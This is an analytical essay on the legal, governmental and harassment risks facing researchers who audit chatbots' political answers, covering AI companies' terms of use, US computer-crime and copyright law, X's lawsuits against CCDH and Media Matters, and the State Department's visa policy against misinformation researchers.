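The best evidence that terms of use deter researchers is nearly three years old. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They focused mainly on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Their work covered bias and disinformation but did not examine political audits separately.

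Their review found few protections for researchers who lost an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they took enforcement action, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Several companies promised not to sue people who looked for security flaws, but these promises mostly covered problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

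Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work, but they withheld most details to protect the researchers. The case they described concerned copyright. The artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Each suspension cost him money because the company gave no refunds. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts. Midjourney then added a warning to its terms for people who knowingly infringe copyright at its expense: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

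Some companies ran researcher access programmes, which gave approved researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues found these programmes limited and slow. Applicants might never hear that a company had rejected them, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. In a shorter account for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, eight of the authors wrote that only a fairly small group chosen by the companies was legally authorised to test models already in wide use.

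Longpre and colleagues drew their evidence on deterrence from informal conversations among themselves and with their peers, who reported that people delayed research, chose safer subjects or shared results only with friends. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. But the evidence may overstate the problem for political audits, since people who try to break a model's safeguards have more reason to worry than people who ask it about taxes. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, even for red teaming.

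#### What has changed since

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise of legal protection to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. They had found no public API or appeals process at Anthropic, which now sells API access and tells suspended users how to appeal. Anthropic's changes matter more to political auditors than OpenAI's promise does, because an audit of ordinary political answers may not count as safety research.

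According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, the programme offers up to $1,000 in API credits and accepts applications from people studying fairness or AI's effects on society. It does not exempt them from the usage policies, but suspended safety researchers may appeal. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, so a researcher who applied in October 2026 to study the midterms would have had to wait until December, after the vote. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI does not renew them.

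Deeper access still comes with conditions. When OpenAI invited safety researchers to test unreleased models, its *Early Access Terms* (2024) gave the company the right to review their prompts and end their access.

### What US law adds

#### Breach of contract

A company that wants to do more than close an auditor's account can most simply sue for breach of contract. A court could order the auditor to stop or to compensate the company for its losses, but losses are hard to show when the auditor has paid for every prompt. OpenAI's May 2025 API agreement also caps a customer's liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a student who had spent $20 in that period would ordinarily owe at most $20. The cap has exceptions, including one for wilful misconduct.

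The apps offer users less protection. OpenAI's consumer terms limit the company's liability but not the user's. Anthropic's consumer terms make users cover its losses and legal fees if they break the terms. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration, but it can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use. Lawsuits against social media researchers have raised the separate question of whether a company can also recover money for the effects of a published finding.

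#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is more alarming because violating it can be a crime. It forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the Act.

Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper proposed the term "algorithm audit", and several others sued the US government in 2016 over the risk that breaching a site's terms could be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Two of the researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaching a site's terms in this way would not be a crime under the CFAA. He dismissed the case because the researchers no longer needed protection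 from the law. Of the rulings on this question, it is the most similar to a case about a chatbot audit that uses invented users, but it does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer, not on why they do so. The ruling helps auditors who use accounts they are entitled to use. However, the Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can close off part of a system.

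In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping pages anyone can view, as hiQ had done with public LinkedIn profiles, probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This reasoning applies less well to chatbots because, as Longpre and colleagues note, the prominent ones generally require accounts and do not display their answers publicly. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using false profiles, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

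An auditor's legal risk increases once a company has told them to stop. In 2016 the same appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, even though Facebook users had given it permission. An auditor who opens new accounts after a ban is therefore in a weaker legal position than one who breached the terms unnoticed.

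In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and a study of political slant is not obviously security research. But to sue under the CFAA, a company usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses. In *Van Buren* the Court described the relevant losses as technological harm, such as corrupted files, and on that reading damage from bad publicity would not qualify.

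When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI made the allegation in its own defence, but it would still give any newsroom's lawyers reason to consider the legal risk of similar testing.

#### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. If a court treated a chatbot's safeguards as such a measure, a jailbreak could violate the law. Asking an ordinary political question would not violate it, because the question doesn't bypass any safeguards.

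Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms and that an exemption would not remove those difficulties. An exemption would not have prevented any company from closing an account. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027, and supporters of an exemption for AI research have to make their case again before then.

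#### A European comparison

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on automated extraction, but European law can override some such terms. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contract terms that forbid this are unenforceable. US copyright law has no equivalent rule.

The directive would help a university more than a newspaper, because the guarantee covers research organisations and cultural institutions. Its value to chatbot auditors is uncertain because it limits what copyright holders can forbid, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a chatbot's answers. It also does not require OpenAI to keep an auditor's account open.

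### Three audits under these rules

#### A student with 500 questions

A politics student writes 500 questions about an election and uses a script to send each one to an API twenty times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objects to the script, because the API is meant for automated use, and sending 10,000 prompts is not a breach if she stays within the rate limits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) should not apply, because she has permission to use the system and her questions don't bypass any technical barrier.

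She could still break the terms by accident. If she asks a model for a fake quotation from a candidate, an automatic filter may flag her account. Lending her API key to a classmate would also break the terms. But both problems are easy to avoid, and a study of how models answer ordinary questions carries very little legal risk.

#### A newsroom with fifty invented users

A newspaper that wanted to know whether ChatGPT treats Republicans and Democrats differently might create fifty accounts under invented names, build up months of chat history on each, and then ask ChatGPT from every account how to vote. This would test the deployed product better than the student's method does, because memory may change the answers. But it would breach OpenAI's terms, which require accurate registration details, even if the reporters typed every message by hand. Using a script would be a second breach.

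The newsroom would have similar trouble with Claude. Anthropic's policy forbids multiple accounts only when people use them to avoid detection, get round safeguards or repeat forbidden requests. But its consumer terms also require correct details and ban scripts. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that, since July 2026, Anthropic may also ask some consumer users for proof of identity, which can include a live selfie. The newsroom would struggle to provide that for fifty invented people.

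A prosecution is unlikely after *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*. A company is more likely to close the accounts, and the newsroom would then lose the account histories it had spent months building. If the newsroom opened new accounts after that, it would strengthen any case against itself.

The reporters could instead use the API and put the invented identity in the prompt, as Törnberg and Schimmel did. This requires no false account, but it shows only how the model responds to a stated identity, not what the app does with stored conversations.

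#### A project that collects real conversations

When a university asks volunteers to donate their political conversations with ChatGPT, the safest method is for the volunteers to export or copy their own chats, remove anything private and send the rest. OpenAI treats users as the owners of their prompts and the answers they receive, so its terms give it little basis for objecting. In the EU, people can also use data protection law to request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.

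A browser extension that copies every answer automatically would give a more complete record, because volunteers would not choose which chats to send. But it would arguably breach OpenAI's ban on programmatic extraction, and the company could suspend the volunteers. The university could not avoid this by logging in to the volunteers' accounts itself, because OpenAI forbids people to share their accounts. If OpenAI told the university to stop and blocked its software, the Power Ventures case suggests that the volunteers' consent would not be a complete defence.

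Privacy law and research ethics impose harder obligations than the terms of use. A conversation about benefits or abortion may reveal details about a volunteer's health and finances, and about relatives who never agreed to take part. The university would still have to protect this information even if OpenAI dropped every relevant clause.

### Fear and actual risk

Longpre and colleagues describe no suspension or lawsuit over an audit of political answers. When the Washington Post and NPR published unflattering results in 2026, the companies' known responses were to dispute the method or correct some of the answers. This is only weak evidence that companies have never banned a political auditor. The public doesn't learn of a closed account unless its owner complains, and the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues kept anonymous could include a political auditor's. A claim for damages might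 also go to arbitration, which is usually private. A court case against a well-known university or newspaper would be much easier to notice, so bans are the more realistic worry.

Auditors have some reason to fear losing their accounts, even if bans are rare. Researchers often use the same account for several projects, so a ban could delay work that has nothing to do with politics. The rules are also vague enough for a company to find a reason for a ban after the fact. OpenAI's consumer terms let it suspend a user whose activity could harm the company. Under the same terms, failing to enforce a rule does not waive OpenAI's right to enforce it later, so an auditor cannot rely on years of tolerance.

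But this fear should mainly affect people who test the apps, since anyone worried about the terms can use an API, as many auditors do. The terms therefore help explain why so much of the evidence concerns models rather than the products that voters use. They do little to explain why so few people repeat API audits, because repeating an audit is no more of a breach than running it the first time.

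The apps' terms discourage repeated testing more than a single test. A team that runs an unauthorised script for one weekend may finish before the company notices, and can still publish if it then loses its account. But recording ChatGPT's answers every week for ten years would require a team to keep its accounts and to keep checking that the rules still allow its work. ConductAtlas has already captured five versions of Anthropic's usage policy. Few universities or foundations would want to commit to a project that the company could end with one email.

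## Lawsuits and government action against researchers

A company that closes an account because an auditor ran a forbidden script is objecting to how the auditor collected data, whereas retaliation is punishment for what a researcher found or said. The two are easy to confuse because a company that dislikes a report can search its terms of use for a breach and sue over that instead. Seeking compensation for the load on its servers suggests that the company objects to the scraping, while seeking advertising revenue lost after the report came out suggests that it objects to the report.

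Nearly all the researchers known to have faced retaliation studied social media, but their experience is the best available guide to what might happen to someone who publishes an unwelcome finding about a chatbot.

### X's lawsuits

#### Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, researches hate and false claims online and presses platforms and advertisers to act on its findings. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), CCDH reported that hate speech on the site had increased. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X sued CCDH in July 2023 and accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

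Most of X's legal claims were about data collection. CCDH had scraped posts, which X's terms forbade, and X alleged that CCDH had used someone else's login to get data from an analytics firm. X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that the reports were false. But it sought tens of millions of dollars, mainly for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of the reports.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X Corp's lawsuit against nonprofit researchers in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that a company seeking damages for harm to its reputation must meet the burden of proof for a claim such as defamation, and cannot avoid it by suing for breach of contract. The Knight Institute and three other groups had made a similar argument in a supporting brief, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal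 Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

Breyer's reasoning would help someone who had audited a chatbot app in breach of its terms. The company could still close the account, but it could not recover damages from the auditor for customers who left after reading the results. However, X appealed, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

CCDH was also fortunate that the case was in California. The state's "anti-SLAPP" law lets judges dismiss early on lawsuits aimed at speech on public matters, and generally makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. Breyer applied it to X's state-law claims. CCDH won in the district court after about eight months, without a trial, but it still had to find lawyers and defend itself.

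#### Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, has been in a much longer legal dispute. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts on X. X sued it that month in a federal court in Texas. X's claims include business disparagement, which requires a false statement that damages a company's trade. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but argued that Media Matters had manufactured the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshing the feed until the two appeared together.

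This is close to a description of a sock puppet audit. Auditors often deliberately create unusual conditions to learn what a system can do, and such a test gives little evidence of how often ordinary users see the result. Anthropic's objection to the Washington Post's word limit was a milder version of the same complaint. An auditor can reduce the risk by describing the set-up exactly and making no claim about how common the result is. That should help at trial, but a company can still sue.

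In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor allowed X's case against Media Matters to go ahead (Hetzner, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media*, 2024). O'Connor had bought and sold shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, in the year X sued, according to financial disclosures described in Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. Media Matters tried to move the case to California, which could have made a large difference because federal courts in Texas do not apply Texas's anti-SLAPP law. In July 2025 an appeals court told O'Connor to reconsider the request because he had not analysed it properly (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025), but he refused again in September.

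In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). The lawsuit was then 29 months old, and the two sides were still fighting over documents. An order like this could be worse for a small research team than the legal bill, because its members might have to identify colleagues and sources to the company they had criticised.

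X has also sued over the reporting in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters asked a California court to stop those cases, arguing that X's own terms of service required it to sue in California. The court blocked the Irish case, but in December 2025 an appeals court lifted the injunction because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*). A research group that lives on grants probably could not absorb that cost as a large newspaper might.

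### Congress and the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on internet platforms, ran the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington. The partnership tracked false claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections and reported some of the posts it found to the platforms, which removed or labelled some of them.

Republicans in Congress saw this as censorship. In April 2023 a House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan subpoenaed the Observatory's documents, and in June Jordan wrote that its research amounted to "the censorship of disfavored speech". In November a committee report accused the partnership of colluding with federal agencies to censor Americans before the 2020 election. By then America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, had sued the Observatory's leaders. Protect Democracy (2026), a legal nonprofit,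 recounts this history in a complaint on behalf of other researchers.

The partnership announced that it would not work on future elections, and by June 2024 the Observatory had lost its funding and its leaders. Stanford denied at the time that outside pressure had made it dismantle the programme and said that the founding grants were running out. Outside pressure and expiring grants may both have contributed, since a donor deciding whether to renew a grant in 2024 would have known that part of the money might be spent on legal fees.

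The Observatory's plan to study one election after another ended, though its published papers survived. Anyone who wanted to question chatbots before every election would be similarly vulnerable, because opponents can anticipate the next round and have years to stop it.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

Media Matters' report on X also led officials to investigate the group. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton looked into whether it had "fraudulently manipulated data" and demanded its records, including internal messages about the analysis. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports in *Media Matters v. Paxton* that a federal court in Washington blocked the demand because of its "chilling effect" on the group's rights. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2025.

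The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also demanded documents from Media Matters in May 2025, while investigating whether campaign groups had organised advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued again, and in August a judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation. The FTC appealed. In February 2026 three civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting Media Matters, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In 2021 an FTC official had publicly contradicted Facebook's excuse for shutting out New York University's researchers, so a regulator that has protected researchers may pursue them after a change of administration.

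The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard is closer to chatbot auditing, because NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories and worked with NPR on its propaganda test. The dispute is about NewsGuard's ratings of news sites, which advertisers use to decide where to place adverts. Conservative publishers complain that the ratings are biased and cost them money. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also approved a merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the new company would not steer adverts according to publishers' politics. NewsGuard sued the FTC in early 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. NewsGuard has to pay for the case out of the same budget as its chatbot tests, whatever the courts decide.

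In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Several had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might be deceptive under consumer protection law and demanded information about how the companies train their models.

Bailey used the test as evidence against the companies he was pursuing. An auditor who finds that a chatbot leans left may therefore have allies among Republican officials. But if a single test question can prompt a letter from a state attorney general, companies have more reason to dispute audits, and auditors have to expect officials to use their results in unintended ways.

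### The visa policy

#### From foreign officials to researchers

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says State Department Memo Confirms Unbounded Scope* notes that the underlying memo, which the government released a year later during a lawsuit, also covers their immediate families. Most of the memo's examples of censorship were things that only governments can do, such as threatening people with arrest for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. The first people affected fitted that description. In July the State Department revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had ordered X to shut down in Brazil, and several colleagues.

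The policy widened in December. A cable told consular officers to search the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for evidence of work in fields including fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety (the teams that deal with abuse on a platform). If they found any, they were to try to rule the applicant ineligible.

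Three days after the cable, the European Commission fined X. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the State Department, recommended a response that included preparing to deport two US permanent residents. On 19 December, Rubio declared one of them, CCDH's chief executive Imran Ahmed, deportable. On 23 December, Rubio barred five people from the country, and Rogers named them on X and gave some of the reasons.

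| Person | Position | What Rogers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European Commissioner | A 2024 letter reminding Musk of X's duties under EU law |
| Imran Ahmed | Chief executive of CCDH | A report on twelve leading sources of anti-vaccine posts, and support for the Digital Services Act |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites | A report on hate speech, and joining an EU code on disinformation |
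| Josephine Ballon | Joint head of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse | A television interview |
| Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Joint head of HateAid | A petition for researchers' access to platform data |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who is now health secretary, was one of the twelve people in CCDH's vaccine report. Rogers' memo to Rubio also cited Ahmed's support for the HateAid petition as a reason to deport him. The petition asked for data under European law, as many researchers do.

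Ahmed sued on Christmas Eve, and the next day a judge barred the government from detaining him. Melford lost her permission to travel and cancelled a January trip to meet donors and speak to students at New York University. One American funder asked her organisation to remove the funder's logo from its website.

#### What researchers gave up

In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) sued Rubio and two other officials. CITR, which had counted the studies of X that were disrupted in 2023, has about 500 members in 47 countries, including 30 to 40 noncitizens living in the United States. The Knight Institute and Protect Democracy represent it.

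In the complaint, seven noncitizen members anonymously describe what they have changed. A research director with permanent residence has moved from content moderation to subjects that seem more neutral and no longer goes to conferences abroad, for fear of being refused re-entry. A data scientist who built tools for detecting coordinated fake accounts now avoids mentioning that the tools can identify misinformation. A professor in the South wrote a book on disinformation but held no public events to promote it; OPB's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026) also covers this account. An adjunct professor who had designed a course on online harms to children left the country.

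Researchers who are American citizens also changed their plans. Rebekah Tromble, a professor at Northeastern University, gave up much of her work on misinformation because it might endanger her foreign students, and turned down at least half a dozen invitations to speak. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, who has audited platforms' moderation, rejected a foreign scholar with outside funding whom he would otherwise have accepted.

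CITR suspended its in-person events in the United States. Noncitizen members would not put their names to its report on the state of the field, and several asked it to remove their names from its website. At the events that still took place, many people stopped signing in. CITR also split its annual summit into two meetings, one abroad and one in the United States, so that nobody had to cross a border. The split cost tens of thousands of dollars, and CITR shelved planned workshops on data access. In August, the Association of Internet Researchers wrote in its *Statement of Support for Coalition for Independent Technology Research* (2026) that its members felt "the weight of the missing books, articles, and conversations".

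These accounts cover only seven people, CITR's lawyers chose them to win a case, and readers cannot check the anonymous ones. The most frightened members may be missing, since some would not let the lawyers describe their experience even anonymously. But much of what the witnesses report doing involved personal sacrifice, and people rarely leave a country or decline to promote their own book for the sake of a lawsuit. The accounts establish that the policy changed some researchers' work, but not how many researchers were affected.

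#### The officials' case

Rubio and his allies believe this kind of research helped suppress Americans' lawful speech. A platform that deletes a post can silence its author as effectively as a law can, and in their view researchers, advertisers and European regulators worked together to get posts deleted. The State Department defended the cable by saying it did not want foreigners coming to the United States "to work as censors muzzling Americans". A spokesperson added that social media companies had once locked the president's accounts.

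This argument has some merit, because several of the targets did more than publish findings. CCDH lobbied Google to remove adverts from two websites, and the Global Disinformation Index rated news sites by their risk of disinformation. HateAid is a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. Someone whose post is removed after such a report may reasonably feel that a foreign law was involved.

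The usual answer is that the platforms made the decisions, and that urging a company to remove a post, or an advertiser to leave a site, is lawful speech. Officials who dislike a rating can criticise it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a related case about federal officials' contacts with platforms, the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused the moderation at issue. It did not rule on whether the contacts were lawful.

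Carrie DeCell, a lawyer for CITR, said of the cable that people who study misinformation are doing what the First Amendment was designed to protect, LAist reported. Her argument fully covers researchers who only publish. It applies less fully to an organisation with official standing under a foreign law, though the government would still have to show that the organisation had used that standing to suppress lawful American speech.

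#### Was the fear subjective?

The government's lawyers first argued that CITR had no injury to sue over, because its members had changed their plans voluntarily and their fear was "subjective". They relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that people who feared secret surveillance could not sue over precautions they had taken against a speculative threat.

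In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected the argument because people who did the same work as Ahmed and Melford did not have to speculate about the threat. The government had already acted against these two leaders of CITR member organisations, and Rubio had said he was ready to expand the list if others did not "reverse course". Boasberg based this part of his ruling on the harm to CITR's own reports and events, so he did not need to decide whether each member could have sued.

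At the hearing in May, the government also argued that it was punishing conduct, specifically helping foreign governments that censor Americans. Its lawyer said that someone who merely advocated content moderation and had no link to a foreign government had "nothing to fear from this policy". Boasberg asked how that was consistent with the researchers and nonprofit leaders on the December list, and the lawyer replied that it would not be fair to judge the policy by those five. Radsch (2026), who watched from the public benches, describes the hearing in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court Hearing*. She is a CITR member and so not a neutral observer. She writes that Boasberg repeatedly asked about a hypothetical policy of deporting everyone with red hair, and that the government's lawyer maintained that each person could contest only their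 own deportation.

#### The stay and its clarification

On 14 July 2026 Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech, and he thought the action against the Brazilian judges at least fitted that aim. He called Breton's case "at most a closer case". But he found that the policy as applied since December mainly burdened people who favoured more moderation, while foreigners who wanted less had no comparable reason to worry. He concluded that CITR was likely to win because the First Amendment forbids the government to take sides in this way.

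The ruling is preliminary and narrower than some people celebrating it suggested. A stay suspends a policy without ordering any official to do anything. Boasberg did not decide whether the government could deport Ahmed or exclude the other four. He also refused CITR's request for an order forbidding retaliation against people who had taken part in the lawsuit, reasoning that the stay had already reduced the danger.

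The two sides soon disagreed about what Boasberg had suspended. CITR asked for a clarification in August, and he granted part of its request on 1 October. He granted the rest on 4 November, confirming that the stay also covers a disputed "paragraph 8", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's list of filings in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The stay lasts only as long as the case, and a higher court could lift it sooner, but a foreign doctoral student choosing a dissertation topic now has to plan further ahead than that.

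### How far this reaches chatbot audits

Some of the people and organisations affected also work on AI, but officials did not give that work as a reason.

| Who | Work on AI | What happened | Was the AI work the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Has investigated ChatGPT | X sued it, a House committee subpoenaed it, and Rubio declared its chief executive deportable | Not on the stated grounds, which concern social media, advertising and EU law |
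| NewsGuard | Tests chatbots for false stories | The FTC demanded documents | Apparently not; the dispute concerns ratings of news sites |
| Matias's laboratory | A possible project on young people's mental health, AI and social media | Matias turned away a foreign scholar | Partly, since he feared that the scholar's work would attract attention under the visa policy |

Matias's case is the only one of the three in which fear of retaliation demonstrably stopped a project involving AI, and that project was not a political audit. There is no sign that the government has acted against the Washington Post, the Danish team, Metaxa and Engler, or Cen and colleagues over their tests of chatbots. X and xAI, which makes Grok, both belong to Musk's group of companies, so an auditor of Grok has some reason to fear a lawsuit like the one X brought against Media Matters. But the Post tested Grok and published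 the result, and no lawsuit is known to have followed.

AI companies have used the courts against critics in other disputes. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The nonprofits were campaigners rather than auditors, but the episode shows that a small organisation can receive a legal demand from an AI company without having broken any terms of use.

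Anything beyond these cases is inference, but the risk probably depends on what an auditor studies. The December cable listed fact-checking and work against misinformation. NPR and NewsGuard's test of whether chatbots repeat Russian propaganda would easily fit that description. A study of whether chatbots favour left-wing parties would not, and the administration might welcome it, since the president has ordered federal agencies to avoid "woke" models. The administration would probably be less receptive to a finding that a model had moved to the right to please the government. If these incentives influence what people choose to study, published audits will contain too many findings the administration welcomes, even if every audit is honest.

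Auditors could also be accused of suppressing speech. The Stanford researchers had told platforms about posts they considered false, and their critics called the resulting removals censorship. Bing also dropped the AI summaries that NPR had reported to Microsoft, but most people would call that a correction. The comparison is imperfect because Bing's summaries were Microsoft's own output, while the deleted posts belonged to members of the public. To avoid the accusation, an auditor can publish the results without asking the company to change anything, though some errors, such as a wrong election date, are too harmful to leave in place.

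The visa policy matters most to American universities, where foreign doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the technical work. A professor who follows Tromble's example and keeps them off sensitive projects will have fewer people to run a weekly audit. A Danish citizen in Copenhagen who has no plans to visit the United States has little reason to fear the policy.

That difference offers a test of how much retaliation explains. If retaliation were the main reason so few people audit chatbots repeatedly, long-running audits should be noticeably more common in Europe, beyond the reach of American subpoenas and immigration officers. But the European projects described so far are also single studies or short series, which suggests that something besides fear of American officials keeps audits short. The test is crude, because European researchers often work with American colleagues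 and X has shown that it will sue abroad.

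## Harassment and self-censorship among researchers

Strangers can also punish researchers for their work without suing them or holding government office. *The Future of Research on Social Technologies* (2024), which came out of a workshop of computing researchers, describes colleagues who have faced harassment, threats and distorted accounts of their work in partisan media and government reports. Researchers who are attacked may switch to a less contentious subject, and those who see it happen may never take up the original subject.

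### How harassment works

Suppose a team at an American state university reports that a popular chatbot refuses more questions about one party than about the other. A partisan website publishes the most striking figure without the caveats and names the lead author. Somebody then posts her home address and phone number, which is known as doxxing. She receives abusive messages and cannot easily tell which threats are serious. Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists for *Under Pressure*. Twenty-five people reported threats of violence against themselves or their families, and six of them thought the threats were credible. Three reported swatting, in which someone tricks the police into sending armed officers after an innocent person.

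Other readers write to the author's dean or funder and demand her dismissal. Even if the university rejects every complaint, she has to explain herself to people who will decide on her promotion. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) and Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab advise that harassment is often a tactic for isolating researchers (CITR, 2026). Complaints to an employer can be an effective way to do this.

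Opponents can also use state public records laws, which let people request documents from a public university, including staff emails. A request may take ten minutes to write, but university staff then have to search years of messages, and lawyers have to decide what to withhold. There seems to be no published estimate of the staff time involved. Journalists use the same laws to check how universities spend public money, so a single request is not harassment, but twenty requests for everything a doctoral student has written about a chatbot probably are. These laws mostly don't cover private universities and newspapers, although answering a subpoena can take them as much time.

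### Who is most exposed

No survey seems to show which technology researchers face the most harassment. Doe and Whittaker cite a 2024 survey in which more than a third of female and non-binary journalists had experienced or been threatened with physical violence, but they give no comparable figure for men.

People who sign their work are easier to find. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents who had never received a threat attributed this to anonymity or to publishing under their organisation's name. Academics can rarely do this because their careers depend on papers published under their own names.

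Junior researchers have less protection than tenured professors, who can lose a year to an attack and still keep their jobs. A doctoral student may have only a year of funding left. The workshop report notes that students may lack the standing to get their institution's protection. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) warns that students and staff who collect data under a professor's supervision may face the legal risk themselves. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), one researcher recalls receiving legal threats over graduate school work and being too frightened to eat. Noncitizens can lose a visa as well as a job, and some witnesses in the lawsuit over the State Department's policy had already changed research topics because of that risk.

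Colleagues apply pressure too. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a survey of US faculty in which 34% reported pressure from peers. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors censored themselves more on every taboo conclusion in the survey. A conservative academic who wants to test chatbots for liberal bias may therefore worry more about colleagues than about strangers online. But most published audits report a left lean, so disapproving colleagues have evidently not prevented that finding from being published.

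### Why self-censorship is hard to measure

A study that nobody ran leaves no published record. Park and Aghassibake, who wrote about immigrants' data privacy during Donald Trump's second term, point out that readers see the finished article but rarely the decisions about risk behind it. Published papers also under-report emotional, physical and legal harm to researchers, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on people at high risk online.

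It is also hard to tell why an auditor stopped. Not applying for another grant because of last year's abuse is a chilling effect, while stopping because a grant has ended is not. Often both reasons apply, and the auditor may not know which was decisive. American courts have no settled test either. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) write in *Chill* that the Supreme Court has never explained how to decide when a claim of chilled speech is enough to bring a case or to win one.

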